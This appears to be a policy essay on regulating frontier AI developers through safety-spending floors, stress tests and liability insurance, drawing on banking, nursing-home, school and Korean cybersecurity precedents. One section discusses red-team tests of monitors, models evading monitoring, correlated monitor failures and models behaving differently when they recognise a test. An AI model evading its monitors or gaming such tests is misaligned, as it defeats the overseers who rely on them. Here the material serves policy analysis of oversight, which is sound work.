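In *Bank Capital Redux* (2021), Jordà, Richter, Schularick and Taylor assembled bank balance sheets for 17 advanced economies going back to 1870. They found no association between higher capital ratios and a lower risk of a banking crisis. But countries whose banks had more capital when a crisis began recovered faster, because lending resumed sooner.

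Despite the first finding, capital may still help prevent crises. Depositors and regulators may demand more capital when banking looks dangerous, which would hide some of the benefit. The study also uses national averages, and a crisis can begin at a few weak banks in a well-capitalised system. Still, the finding seriously challenges the claim that a higher ratio will prevent crises.

The finding on recoveries fits what equity does. Equity can't stop borrowers from defaulting, but a bank that still has some afterwards can keep lending. A high ratio can be justified even if capital doesn't make crises rarer, because halving the cost of each crisis saves as much on average as halving the number of crises.

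### Trying the same test on a safety share

Suppose a regulator wanted to stress-test the developer that spends $3 billion of its $9 billion research budget on safety. It could write a scenario in which one of the developer's models causes $5 billion of damage, and estimate who would be harmed. But the $3 billion has already been spent, so none of it is left to cover the damage. The regulator could only test whether the developer's cash, equity and insurance would be enough.

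A financial scenario can test the narrower question of whether the developer could keep paying for safety work in a bad year. The one-third requirement shrinks whenever the developer cuts its research budget, even if its existing models stay in use. A regulator could require the developer to show it could maintain the full $3 billion for a year or two. That would make the spending more reliable, but it wouldn't show whether $3 billion was enough.

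To find that out, a regulator has to test what the spending has produced. The closest equivalent to a bank stress test is to have testers attack the developer's safeguards. They might try to get a model to help with a cyberattack, or instruct a model to evade the system that monitors it, and count how often these attempts succeed.

| Step | Bank capital | Safety share | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
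| Starting point | Equity of 10 | $3 billion, already spent | The monitoring and access limits in use |
| Scenario | A severe recession | An accident that does $5 billion of damage | A model tries to evade its monitoring |
| Calculation | Subtract losses from equity | None possible | Count the attempts that succeed |
| Result | The lowest capital ratio | The share is still one-third | A failure rate for the attacks tried |

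If a monitor catches 300 out of 300 attempts in such a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, because a monitor that misses one attempt in 100 has about a 5 percent chance of catching 300 in a row. At that rate, if models made 10,000 such attempts a month in real use, about 100 could get through. This calculation assumes that real attempts resemble the test ones. A model might also recognise the test and behave differently, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a portfolio of mortgages.

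Combining safeguards helps less if they share weaknesses. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of attempts will together miss only 1 percent if their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 10 percent if they make the same mistakes. Bank stress tests have a similar gap because they leave out how trouble at one large bank spreads to others. Barr argues that the Fed should compensate with conservative assumptions elsewhere. An AI regulator could likewise assume that similar monitors fail together unless the developer shows otherwise.

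The dispute over publishing the Fed's models would also arise with these tests. A developer that knew the exact attacks could train its monitor to catch them but leave it weak against others, much as banks bought hedges that worked only in the test. Regulators could publish the kinds of attack and the pass mark, but keep the individual attacks secret and change them regularly.

A failed safeguards test also doesn't show how much the developer should spend. In the first US bank stress test, in 2009, regulators found that 10 of 19 large banks needed a total of $75 billion more capital. They gave the banks six months to raise it, and nine of the ten did so from private investors. But if a monitor misses 20 percent of attacks, fixing it might take a week of engineering or a discovery nobody has made yet. The regulator can require the developer to fix the monitor or restrict the model, but it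 can't convert the test result into a higher safety share.

### When risk is low for other reasons

A developer's models may pose little risk for reasons that have little to do with its safety work. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting on unintended goals was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training, which aims to give a model the intended goals.

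Gan's formula, in which safety knowledge scales down the hazard, shows why the distinction matters. Suppose one developer has no safety knowledge and weak models with a risk of 0.1 percent a month. Another has stronger models with a risk of 1 percent a month, and enough safety knowledge to cut it by nine-tenths. Both have a hazard of 0.1 percent a month, so a regulator that looked only at the hazard would rate them equally safe. When the first developer builds models as strong as the second's, its hazard rises to 1 percent a month.

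METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A favourable result from such methods shouldn't reassure a regulator much. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer who saw only the published material would therefore have formed too favourable a view.

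An earlier METR review, which covered a different risk, was more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 report had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or the company's less capable models automating research and development. After seeing some non-public material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this claim. The claim could still be true, but a regulator that relied on developers' own risk reports would need reviewers with access to such material.

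Bank supervisors face a milder version of the problem with capability. The Fed's published breakdown showed that the banks' 2026 results improved because of projected interest income. An AI regulator could ask for a similar breakdown, with one estimate of the risk if the safeguards work and another if they fail completely. It could also require developers to repeat the safeguards test assuming the model is more capable than current evaluations indicate. If the safeguards work only for today's models, the developer would have to improve them before releasing a stronger one, whatever share of its budget it had already spent on safety.

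## How a developer can meet the spending share and be no safer

A developer that must put a third of its $9 billion research budget into safety still decides what to buy, what to label as safety and, to some extent, how large the budget appears. Suppose it spends $1 billion, or 11 percent of the budget, on safety when the rule takes effect. It needs another $2 billion to reach a third, but it can comply without making its models any safer or telling an outright lie.

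### Spending that takes little effort

If a rule required 1,000 safety researchers, a developer would look for the cheapest people who qualified. Under a spending rule, low prices don't help, because the developer must spend the $3 billion anyway. It would instead choose items that use little of what it is short of, such as its best researchers' time, and that don't delay a release.

A developer could meet the spending share by running larger automated tests, without making its models any safer. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 5 percent of test conversations. A test of 1,800 conversations measures that rate to within about 1 percentage point. A test of 180,000 conversations measures it to within 0.1 point and costs a hundred times as much, but the model still gives dangerous instructions just as often. The full cost counts as safety spending, and the larger test needs hardly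 any extra staff.

### Changing the accounts instead of the work

The developer can also relabel work it already does. Suppose it spends $1 billion a year on making its chatbot's answers more accurate. A model that invents facts can hurt people, so calling this safety work is defensible, and it raises the reported share from 11 to 22 percent. The developer then pays for $3 billion of its other research through an affiliated company, which licenses the results back. This cuts its own research budget from $9 billion to $6 billion, so the $2 billion labelled as safety is now a third of the budget, even though the developer has done no additional safety work.

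A drafter can block the transfer to the affiliate by calculating the share for the whole corporate group. Measuring the share in computing power instead of money also helps. Gan cites research showing that computing power can be detected and measured, and that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or serving customers. Relabelling is harder to stop, because this information doesn't show whether a training run was meant to make a model safer or more capable.

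### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

Some research serves both safety and commercial goals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then favours the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which also helped turn language models into products people would pay for.

The AI Futures Project assumes in its own projections that if 25 percent of computing power went to safety research, the side effects would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of computing power used directly for capability research.

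An extra 5 percent matters more when the developer does less capability research. In Gan's model, the pace of that research rises with the square root of the computing power it receives. If capability research goes from 50 to 55 percent of the total, the 18-month period Gan studies ends about half a month early. But if the government has limited capability research to 5 percent, as the AI Futures Project suggests, an extra 5 percent doubles it. By Gan's formula, the period would last about 28 months instead of 33. So side effects that hardly matter under a spending floor alone could undo a substantial part of a slowdown.

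### Precautions that don't count

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) examines jobs that an employer can measure only in part. In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks that are equally tiring per hour. If the employer pays for results on the one task it can measure, the worker puts all the effort there. An employer that needs both tasks done can do better by paying a fixed wage, provided the worker will make some effort without a bonus. In one of their examples, paying teachers based on test scores could draw them away from whatever the tests leave out.

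A safety share rewards spending in much the same way. Suppose a developer has 30 engineers doing safety research, which the rule counts, and 30 checking new products before release, which it treats as ordinary product development. If the developer moves 20 of the checkers into research, its counted staff rises from 30 to 50, but only 10 people are left checking products, and it may end up less safe. Some of the most useful precautions involve almost no spending, such as waiting a month before a release or refusing to connect a model to a power company's controls. They reduce the developer's revenue but don't bring it closer to the one-third share.

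A drafter could broaden the definition of safety work to include product checks, but this would also make relabelling easier, because developers would have a better case for counting accuracy work and customer support. Rewording the definition can't remove both problems.

A floor can also lower spending at the most careful companies. Suppose three developers spend 6, 10 and 14 percent on safety, an average of 10. A floor of 10 percent should raise the average to 11.3 by bringing the first developer up to 10. But the developer at 14 percent may have been spending extra to reassure its customers. Once the law defines an acceptable level, meeting it may reassure them just as well, and shareholders can ask why the company spends more. If it cuts its share to 10 percent, the average falls back to 10.

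### Making developers publish the work

The AI Futures Project proposes to address relabelling by requiring developers to publish the code and results of everything they run on the mandated computing power. An auditor would then mostly have to confirm that the work is public. This is much easier than deciding what the work was for, because developers know more about their work than a regulator does and most projects will mix safety and capability research.

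Requiring developers to publish what they discover with the mandated computing power removes the reward for cheating. Suppose a new training method costs $100 million to discover and is worth $300 million to the developer if nobody else has it, but only $50 million if every competitor does. A developer that discovers the method on its ordinary computing power and keeps it secret gains $200 million. If it uses the mandated computing power instead, it must publish the method and loses $50 million.

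A mandate requires the developer to use the computing power on something, whereas that calculation treats the $100 million as an avoidable cost. The developer may still prefer a published method worth $50 million to safety research with no commercial value, unless helping competitors would cost it more than $50 million. Publication therefore weakens the incentive to do capability research under a safety label, but may not remove it. It also does little to discourage pointless work, because a developer loses nothing by publishing the results of 180,000 test conversations, though outside researchers could at least see what the money had bought and complain.

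The AI Futures Project admits a more serious drawback, which is that a developer may keep its newest code and algorithms out of published experiments so that competitors can't copy them. Its safety researchers would then study older or simpler systems. A monitor that catches every attempt by last year's model to deceive it might miss many attempts by the model the company is about to release.

To limit this, the proposal would let developers withhold some code with advance approval, such as code that would reveal how a model is built. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further exceptions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and would have to ensure that any progress on capabilities was still published. Each exception makes the research more relevant, but someone would again have to judge what counts as capability research. A developer could instead donate the computing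 power to independent safety nonprofits, which have no reason to disguise capability research but would presumably have less access to the newest models.

### Minimum staffing in US nursing homes

Regulators in other fields have set input requirements for decades, and economists have studied those for US nursing homes most closely. Most states set a minimum number of nurses or of nursing hours per resident per day.

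Chen and Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, followed individual homes in California and Ohio as minimum staffing rules changed. Nursing hours per resident rose by 5 percent on average. But the rules counted an aide's hour the same as a professional nurse's, and homes shifted towards aides, whose hours cost less. The rules also didn't count staff who support residents indirectly, and homes employed fewer of them. Even so, inspectors found fewer severe deficiencies, and some conditions that need intensive nursing improved.

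California raised its minimum again in 2018, from 3.2 to 3.5 hours. Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*, compared the changes in California homes with those in neighbouring states that had kept their rules. The comparison accounts for regional trends, but not for other changes specific to California at the time. Staffing rose by 0.18 hours, or 4.8 percent. Of 13 measures of quality, only incontinence among long-stay residents clearly improved. Improvements in two others, pressure ulcers and returns to hospital, met only a weaker statistical standard, which about one measure in 13 would meet by chance alone.

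The two studies may have reached different results because the homes started with different staffing levels, and extra hours probably help most where staffing is worst. Bowblis and Brunt's figures imply that California homes already averaged about 3.8 hours before the 2018 change, which was above the new minimum.

A much larger study by Werner and colleagues appeared in *Health Affairs* in March 2026. According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, it followed nearly 6,900 nursing homes over 14 years in 22 states, 11 of which had no mandate. Mandates raised staffing without the wave of closures that the industry had predicted. Annual labour costs rose by about $273,000 per home and net patient revenue by $546,000, for reasons Werner couldn't fully explain. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers, points out that the added staff were practical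 nurses and aides, not registered nurses, and that the study didn't examine whether homes cut other departments, such as housekeeping. The substitution that Chen and Grabowski found may have happened in these homes too.

Many nursing homes also broke the staffing rules. Paek, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found in *The Impact Of State Nursing Home Staffing Standards On Nurse Staffing Levels* that homes raised staffing by less than state standards required. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that in late 2023, more than two-thirds of homes in New York and more than half in Massachusetts were below their state's minimum. An hour of nursing is far easier to define than a dollar of AI safety research, so a regulator shouldn't expect better compliance from AI developers without stronger enforcement.

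All of these rules set an amount of care rather than a share of spending. When the federal government was considering its own staffing minimum, some groups suggested requiring nursing homes to spend a minimum share of revenue on direct care, which would have been much closer to a safety spending mandate. *Understanding Nursing Home Spending and Staff Levels* found no association, in a national sample, between the share of revenue a home spent on nursing staff and the hours of nursing each resident received.

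Differences in revenue probably explain much of this. Homes with many residents on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, spend a larger share of their revenue on staff but still have limited staffing, according to *Nursing Home Staffing Expenditures and Levels are Impaired by High Medicaid Payer-Mix* (2025). Suppose one home receives $200 a day per resident and spends 50 percent on nursing, while another receives $400 and spends 35 percent. If nursing costs $35 an hour, the first home provides each resident with 2.9 hours a day and the second provides 4. Only the first home would meet a 40 percent spending requirement.

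A small developer that spends half its budget on safety may do less safety work than a large one that spends a tenth, even if their models are equally dangerous. Drafters could address this by also requiring a minimum amount of safety work for each model above a certain level of capability.

### The 65 percent rules for US schools

In the mid-2000s, a campaign group called First Class Education tried to make US school districts spend at least 65 percent of their operating budgets "in the classroom". The national average was about 61 percent. Texas adopted the rule by executive order in 2005, and Georgia passed a law. Bracey (2006), in *A Policy Maker's Guide to "The 65% Solution" Proposals*, found no empirical reason for choosing 65. The campaign argued that other states could exceed that share because four very different states already did.

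The definition counted athletic coaches and team uniforms as classroom spending, but not librarians, counsellors or teacher training. A school could therefore have moved closer to 65 percent by taking money from training its teachers to teach reading better and spending it on football uniforms.

The Georgia Department of Education's *Minimum Direct Classroom Expenditures* also shows how a denominator can shrink, because it left building leases out of total operating spending. A district that spends $62 of every $100 on classrooms could have its landlord take over $5 of maintenance in return for a higher rent. The counted total would fall to $95, and the classroom share would rise to 65.3 percent with no more money for teaching.

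Standard & Poor's compared classroom spending with test results in nine states. Bracey reports that the correlation was essentially zero in every state except Florida, where it was small. Minnesota had many districts above 65 percent and many below it.

| Share of budget spent on instruction | Number of districts | Average share of pupils proficient in reading and maths |
|---|---|---|
| Under 55% | 3 | 65% |
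| 55–60% | 35 | 73% |
| 60–65% | 152 | 74% |
| 65–70% | 142 | 73% |
| Over 70% | 3 | 72% |

This comparison tests only the idea behind the rule. It covers districts at one point in time and doesn't account for parents' incomes or total spending. For example, a rich district that spends 61 percent of its $15,000 per pupil in classrooms spends $9,150 there, while a poor one that spends 66 percent of $10,000 spends $6,600. Bracey accepts that a district that raised its share might still improve. Some evidence also supports classroom spending. In a model commissioned by the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank, more instructional spending raised pass rates in Texas, while more total spending did not. But even if that result is right, it doesn't make 65 percent the correct share for every district.

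Nobody seems to have carefully measured how the rules affected spending. In Georgia, districts had to reach 65 percent or raise their share by two percentage points a year. Districts could get a waiver by beating the state average on graduation rates, test scores or federal progress targets, which suggests that the state cared more about results than about spending.

By the time a state commission reviewed the rule, 43 of 180 districts had waivers and others had missed the target without one. The recession had also cut districts' budgets. According to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation, the commission recommended dropping the rule, and its co-chair, the senator who had carried the original bill, said it had no relevance to academic performance. State Affairs' *Does Georgia Spend Too Much on School Administrators Instead of Teachers?* reports that instruction made up about 65 percent of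 Georgia's school spending in 2021, slightly less than in 1996. These figures show no lasting increase, although they may not use the rule's definition.

Texas repealed its rule sooner, in June 2009 (Zehr, 2009, *Texas Accountability Law Touches on High Schools*). The chair of its senate education committee said that many districts couldn't meet the requirement and that the definition left out too much, according to a news story quoted by the blog Off the Kuff (2009).

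### South Korea's 7 percent for information security

South Korea's rule for financial firms is the closest of the three to a safety share. It set a minimum of 7 percent of a firm's IT budget for information security, which resembles AI safety in that success means no incidents occur.

Spending is now above that level. Financial and insurance firms put an average of 9.6 percent of their IT budgets into security, compared with 6.4 percent for Korean companies generally and about 13 percent for leading financial institutions worldwide, according to *Financial watchdog chief warns Korean firms underinvest in cybersecurity amid hacks* (Jun, 2025). The rule may have helped raise spending, but these averages can't show that it did. Financial firms have more to protect than most companies and would probably spend more anyway, and foreign institutions spend a larger share without the Korean rule.

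Meeting the minimum didn't prevent a major breach at Lotte Card, a credit card company. In 2025, hackers stole personal and financial information on about 2.97 million of its customers. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lotte Card's Information Security Budget Share Plunged to 9% Last Year*, the company's security budget was 9.66 billion won, or 9.0 percent of its 107.8 billion won IT budget. That was about 2.1 billion won more than the 7 percent rule would have required. The share had been 14.2 percent in 2020.

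The share fell at five of the eight major card companies and rose at three, with an average drop of about 0.9 points across the eight. Lotte Card's decline looks like a careful firm letting its share fall towards the floor, but there are no comparable firms outside the rule to show whether the floor caused any of the declines.

The minimum also didn't grow with the threat, because it depended only on the IT budget. Over five years, the number of times the eight companies had to respond to hacking rose 1,554 percent while the related budget rose 22 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Card Companies' Hacking Responses Surge 1,554%... Budget Sees Only Modest Increase* (2025).

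None of this shows that the rule failed. Lotte Card might have suffered a worse or earlier breach if it had spent less. The eight companies reported only four security breaches in five years (The Asia Business Daily, *Credit Card Companies Report 144 System Failures and 4 Security Breaches*), far too few to compare high spenders with low ones.

Lotte Card's owner, the investment firm MBK Partners, answered accusations of neglect by saying that the card company's IT investment from 2020 to 2024 had equalled 40 percent of its net profit. An AI developer that had met its required share of spending on safety could make the same kind of defence after an accident, so drafters should state in the mandate that compliance doesn't excuse negligence.

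Korean regulators have since put more weight on results. *디지털금융 종합혁신방안* (2020), a government plan for digital finance, proposed setting clear security principles, letting firms decide how to meet them, and imposing larger fines on firms that didn't. After the 2025 breaches, the authorities promised punitive fines that would reflect the impact of an incident, according to The Korea Times (2025). Amended rules still let regulators cut a fine by up to 40 percent for a firm that has invested consistently in data protection, Herald Business reports, though the head of the financial watchdog has promised heavier punishment for firms that comply only superficially.

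### Why a crude floor might still be better than none

The best argument for a spending floor is that it can improve safety even though developers will waste some of the money. If they now spend far less than they should, the first extra projects are likely to be the most valuable, and even a badly run programme may include some of them. The nursing studies fit this argument. Homes met the requirement by using aides instead of nurses, and residents in Chen and Grabowski's study were still better off. Illinois tried paying for higher staffing through Medicaid instead of requiring it, and *Health Impacts of Nursing Home Staffing* (2026) found modest improvements in some aspects of residents' health.

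Gan's formula for safety knowledge gives a rough estimate of how much waste would reduce the benefit of a spending floor. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent makes knowledge grow 36 percent faster. If half the extra computing power achieves nothing, the effective share is 9.9 percent and knowledge still grows 20 percent faster, which is more than half the benefit.

A spending floor might still improve safety even if the developer labels some capability research as safety research. Suppose all the extra computing power comes from customers, and half of it goes to capability research instead of being wasted. By Gan's formulas, the developer reaches the end of the 18-month period about half a month sooner but with about 17 percent more safety knowledge. Those numbers depend on Gan's assumed return to safety research. If the true return is close to zero, the floor only uses up customers'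 computing power and makes the danger arrive sooner.

A floor also reduces the competitive disadvantage of being careful. A developer that voluntarily moves a tenth of its computing power to safety falls behind competitors that don't. If all of them must do it, the careful developer falls behind much less.

Regulators can also enforce a spending minimum before anyone gets hurt. Payroll records showed which homes in New York were understaffed, whether or not a resident had suffered. An auditor could similarly find in March that a developer had used only 2 percent of its computing power for safety so far that year, and order it to catch up. The AI Futures Project adds that a minimum makes bribery easier to expose, because an official can defend accepting a weak risk assessment as a difference of opinion but cannot excuse a missing 3 percent that way.

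## Requiring AI developers to hold funds against losses

The equivalent of bank capital would be money that belongs to a developer's owners, is still there after an accident, and can absorb losses so that other people get paid. A safety share can't do this because the developer has already spent the money. A drafter who wants developers to be able to absorb losses, as banks must, needs a separate rule requiring them to own, set aside or insure for a given sum.

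That rule also depends on developers being legally liable for harm. When a borrower defaults, the bank's equity falls without anyone going to court. But when criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear the loss, and the developer pays only if the law makes it liable. The comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) make this point about insurance, which "likely will not work without liability". The same is true of equity, because victims gain nothing from a developer's $100 billion if the developer has no legal duty to compensate them.

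### Four ways to provide the money

A minimum net asset requirement would be closest to the banking rule. A regulator might require a developer's assets to exceed its debts by $20 billion. The developer could still use the money, as a bank lends out its equity, and the regulator could restrict dividends or new training runs if net assets fell below $25 billion. But some of a developer's assets would lose value in an accident. A model that has just caused a disaster is worth much less than it cost to train. The rule should therefore count only assets likely to keep their value, such as cash and government bonds. Bank regulators similarly exclude goodwill from CET1.

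A **trust fund** is money that the developer hands to a trustee, who can pay it only to victims. Unlike bank equity, this money is set aside, so the developer can't use it for anything else. With a **bond**, a financial firm promises to pay victims up to a fixed sum and then recovers the money from the developer. The firm will check whether the developer can repay it, but has less reason to check whether the developer's models are safe.

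Under **compulsory liability insurance**, a developer must pay an insurer a yearly premium, and the insurer pays claims up to the policy's limit. The insurer loses money when accidents happen, so it has a reason to inspect the developer beforehand, set conditions and charge riskier developers more.

In a **mutual pool**, developers insure one another through a company they own together. Suppose five developers each put in $2 billion. If one causes an accident with claims of $8 billion, the pool pays in full and each member loses $1.6 billion. Members therefore have a reason to watch each other. But if a flaw common to all five models causes $8 billion of claims against each developer, the pool has $10 billion to cover $40 billion of claims and pays 25 cents on the dollar. Mehta suggests this could begin with a trick for getting around one developer's safeguards that also works on similar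 systems elsewhere.

| Form | Who pays after an accident | Who monitors beforehand | What makes the sum adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum net assets | The developer, so its owners bear the loss | The owners, and a regulator that checks the accounts | Assets that keep their value and few competing debts |
| Trust fund or bond | The trustee, or the bond issuer, which then bills the developer | Mostly nobody, though a bond issuer checks the developer's finances | A sum close to the likely claims |
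| Liability insurance | The insurer, up to the limit | The insurer, if it can judge safety | A high limit, few exclusions and a sound insurer |
| Mutual pool | All the members | The pool's staff and the other members | Enough money for several accidents at once |

A government can also run a fund for a whole industry. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that funds like this give companies the weakest incentives of any form of insurance, because a careless company pays the same tax as a careful one. Such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation.

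### Whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion

Cristian Trout, who published that paper in December 2025, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that could benefit from an insurance mandate. Trout (2026) states in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the research was complete before the job began and that the company did not pay for it.

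The paper tests whether frontier developers are judgment-proof. Nobody knows how large their liabilities might be, so Trout used $20 billion, roughly the most any one company can insure. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could easily pay. Small start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, since they mostly own software, a brand and know-how, which are hard to sell in bankruptcy. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to pay, but only if investors were willing to put in more money after a disaster.

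Trout concluded, with some surprise, that a shortage of assets is not the industry's main problem. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, and considers other pressures at least as important. Developers are racing for market share, competitors can copy safety research without paying for it, and young companies tend to neglect rare disasters. One developer's accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation, but each developer would rather let the others pay for prevention.

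The point about Altman and Musk rests on intuition rather than evidence, and the broader conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure. A company that can easily pay $20 billion is still judgment-proof against an accident that costs $1 trillion. But Trout has identified a real weakness in rules that only require a developer to hold money. Such rules rely on the owners' fear of losing that money, which may have little influence on managers who expect to win an enormous market.

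### What Anthropic's 2026 accounts would cover

Trout's figures for Anthropic are out of date. The paper put the company's revenue at about $2 billion a year, but *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Anthropic published its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. The company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At the end of June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks with more cash, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

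The table compares that cash with a $2 billion insurance policy. Trout's figures for the costs of the cyberattack and the pandemic only give a sense of scale, since AI caused neither event.

| Claims | Share a $2 billion policy would pay | Share $131 billion of cash would pay |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack | 20% | 100% |
| $20 billion, Trout's test | 10% | 100% |
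| $200 billion | 1% | 66% |
| $16 trillion, the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the US | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Anthropic could pay the $20 billion with 15 percent of its cash. Its cash flow was $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and at that rate it would need about two and a half years to replace the money.

The last column is optimistic because other people may have claims on the same cash. Anthropic has committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power, according to Rijo. Earlier reports gave lower totals. Mowshowitz said about $800 billion, and the headline of Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, mentions $441 billion. A regulator would have to define what counts. Anthropic gets computing power in return and can pay for it out of revenue as long as customers stay, so these commitments differ from ordinary debts. But if an accident drove customers away, suppliers might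 claim damages for broken contracts.

Suppose Anthropic owed victims $200 billion and suppliers $90 billion, about a tenth of the commitments. If both groups ranked equally in a bankruptcy, the $131 billion would cover about 45% of each claim. Victims would receive about $90 billion, instead of the $131 billion they would get as the only creditors. A trust fund avoids this because suppliers can't claim the money in it.

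Reported equity can also be misleading. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic recorded a "loss" of about $80 billion because its shares had risen in value and it had to revalue notes linked to them. A rule based on reported equity could therefore have penalised the company for doing well. A regulator would have to decide whether such notes count as debt or capital. They can absorb losses if they are certain to become shares, but not if the holders can demand repayment.

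### Why the share price is not capital

Investors may value a developer at many times its cash, but by the standard bank regulators use, that value would not count as protection for victims. Regulators don't count a bank's market value as capital, so its CET1 stays the same even if its share price doubles.

An accident that led to claims against an AI developer would also reduce its share price. Suppose a developer's shares are worth $1,000 billion, and nearly all of that value depends on the large profits investors expect later. An accident then leads to claims of $200 billion, and customers start to leave.

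If investors think the business is still worth $300 billion before paying the claims, the developer can raise the $200 billion by selling new shares, though the buyers will want two-thirds of the company. If they think it is worth only $150 billion, the developer can't raise the money, even though the day before the accident its shares were worth five times the claims. The buyers' $200 billion would all go to victims, so even if they received the whole company, they would own only $150 billion worth of business.

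A developer could also be harmed by another company's accident. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports Anthropic's warning that it could suffer from a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI. Such an incident would also be a problem for a mutual pool, because its members might have to refill it when none of them can sell shares at a good price.

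A high share price gives an AI developer's owners something to lose, much as franchise value does for a bank's owners. This may make them more careful, but a regulator shouldn't rely on the share price to cover losses.

### A narrow mandate with a specialised insurer

Developers' existing insurance probably covers the common mistakes of today's AI models, but Trout is almost certain that it excludes failures of critical infrastructure and nuclear accidents. Even ordinary claims can exceed it, as when Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). The company has also agreed to cover some other parties' losses without limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that a catastrophe might be beyond insurers'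 expertise as well as their capacity.

One of the two mandates that Trout's paper compares is broad and would make many companies buy about $100 million of insurance against all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete to sell it, exclude catastrophes if the rule let them, and mostly wait to see what claims came in. The largest developers would use a captive, an insurance company that they own and that insures only them. Trout objects to captives, and to letting developers simply hold a minimum of assets, because neither brings in an independent party that loses money if the developer is careless.

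The mandate Trout prefers has these features:

- It applies only to the few developers at the frontier.
- It covers specific catastrophes, and insurers can't exclude attacks on infrastructure or harm from biological and chemical weapons.
- Each developer needs cover of about $2 billion or more.
- The insurer must have a high financial strength rating and can't be a captive.

The ordinary market probably wouldn't supply this cover. After talking to insurers, Trout expected a few of them to sell cover of a few hundred million dollars, for 6 to 10 percent of the limit a year, but expected cover much above $500 million to be unavailable. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, it could make insurers offer the cover together through a joint underwriting association, which would probably charge more.

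Whether insurers underwrite jointly or developers own a mutual, one insurer would cover the whole frontier industry, which Trout considers an advantage. An insurer with competitors may pay to make a client safer and then lose that client to a cheaper insurer. An insurer that covers every developer benefits from safety research no matter which developer uses it. The US nuclear industry has both arrangements. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint underwriter, employs engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Plant operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Serious safety incidents at US plants have fallen by more than 90%. Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but government inspectors were also working in those plants, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

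Trout also wants developers to be strictly liable for these catastrophes, meaning liable whether or not they were negligent. Under a negligence rule, courts usually compare a company with normal practice in its industry. A single insurer would then have little reason to pay for research that raised the standard, because its other clients might fall below it. The usual objection to strict liability is its cost. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that it makes customers pay twice, since many victims already have health or other insurance and businesses pass on the cost of their own insurance. That objection is weaker for a mandate limited to catastrophes, because victims' policies often exclude catastrophes too.

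A $2 billion policy would add very little to what Anthropic could already pay. At a premium of 10 percent of the limit, it would cost $200 million a year, about one day of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. So for the richest developers, the benefit of the mandate would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions. If a small developer caused the losses, the $2 billion could be most of what victims receive.

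### What happened with cyber insurance

The best evidence against relying on insurers comes from cyber insurance, which pays for losses from data breaches and other attacks on computers. In 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would learn which precautions worked and charge less to companies that took them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this mostly didn't happen and that it would be even harder with AI.

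Cyber insurers lacked data on attacks, because companies didn't have to report most of them and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. They also struggled to judge how secure a client was. Most relied on questionnaires, which can establish that a company encrypts its data but not how well. As a result, they usually set premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security saved little or nothing.

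Suppose two AI developers have the same revenue and each buys $2 billion of cover. One has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a claim for the full amount, and the other has a 0.2 percent chance because its safeguards are better. Ignoring the insurer's costs, fair premiums would be $20 million and $4 million. An insurer that can't tell the developers apart charges both $12 million. It stays solvent, but the careful developer's safeguards don't lower its premium. This is the case in Shavell's model where the insurer can't observe care.

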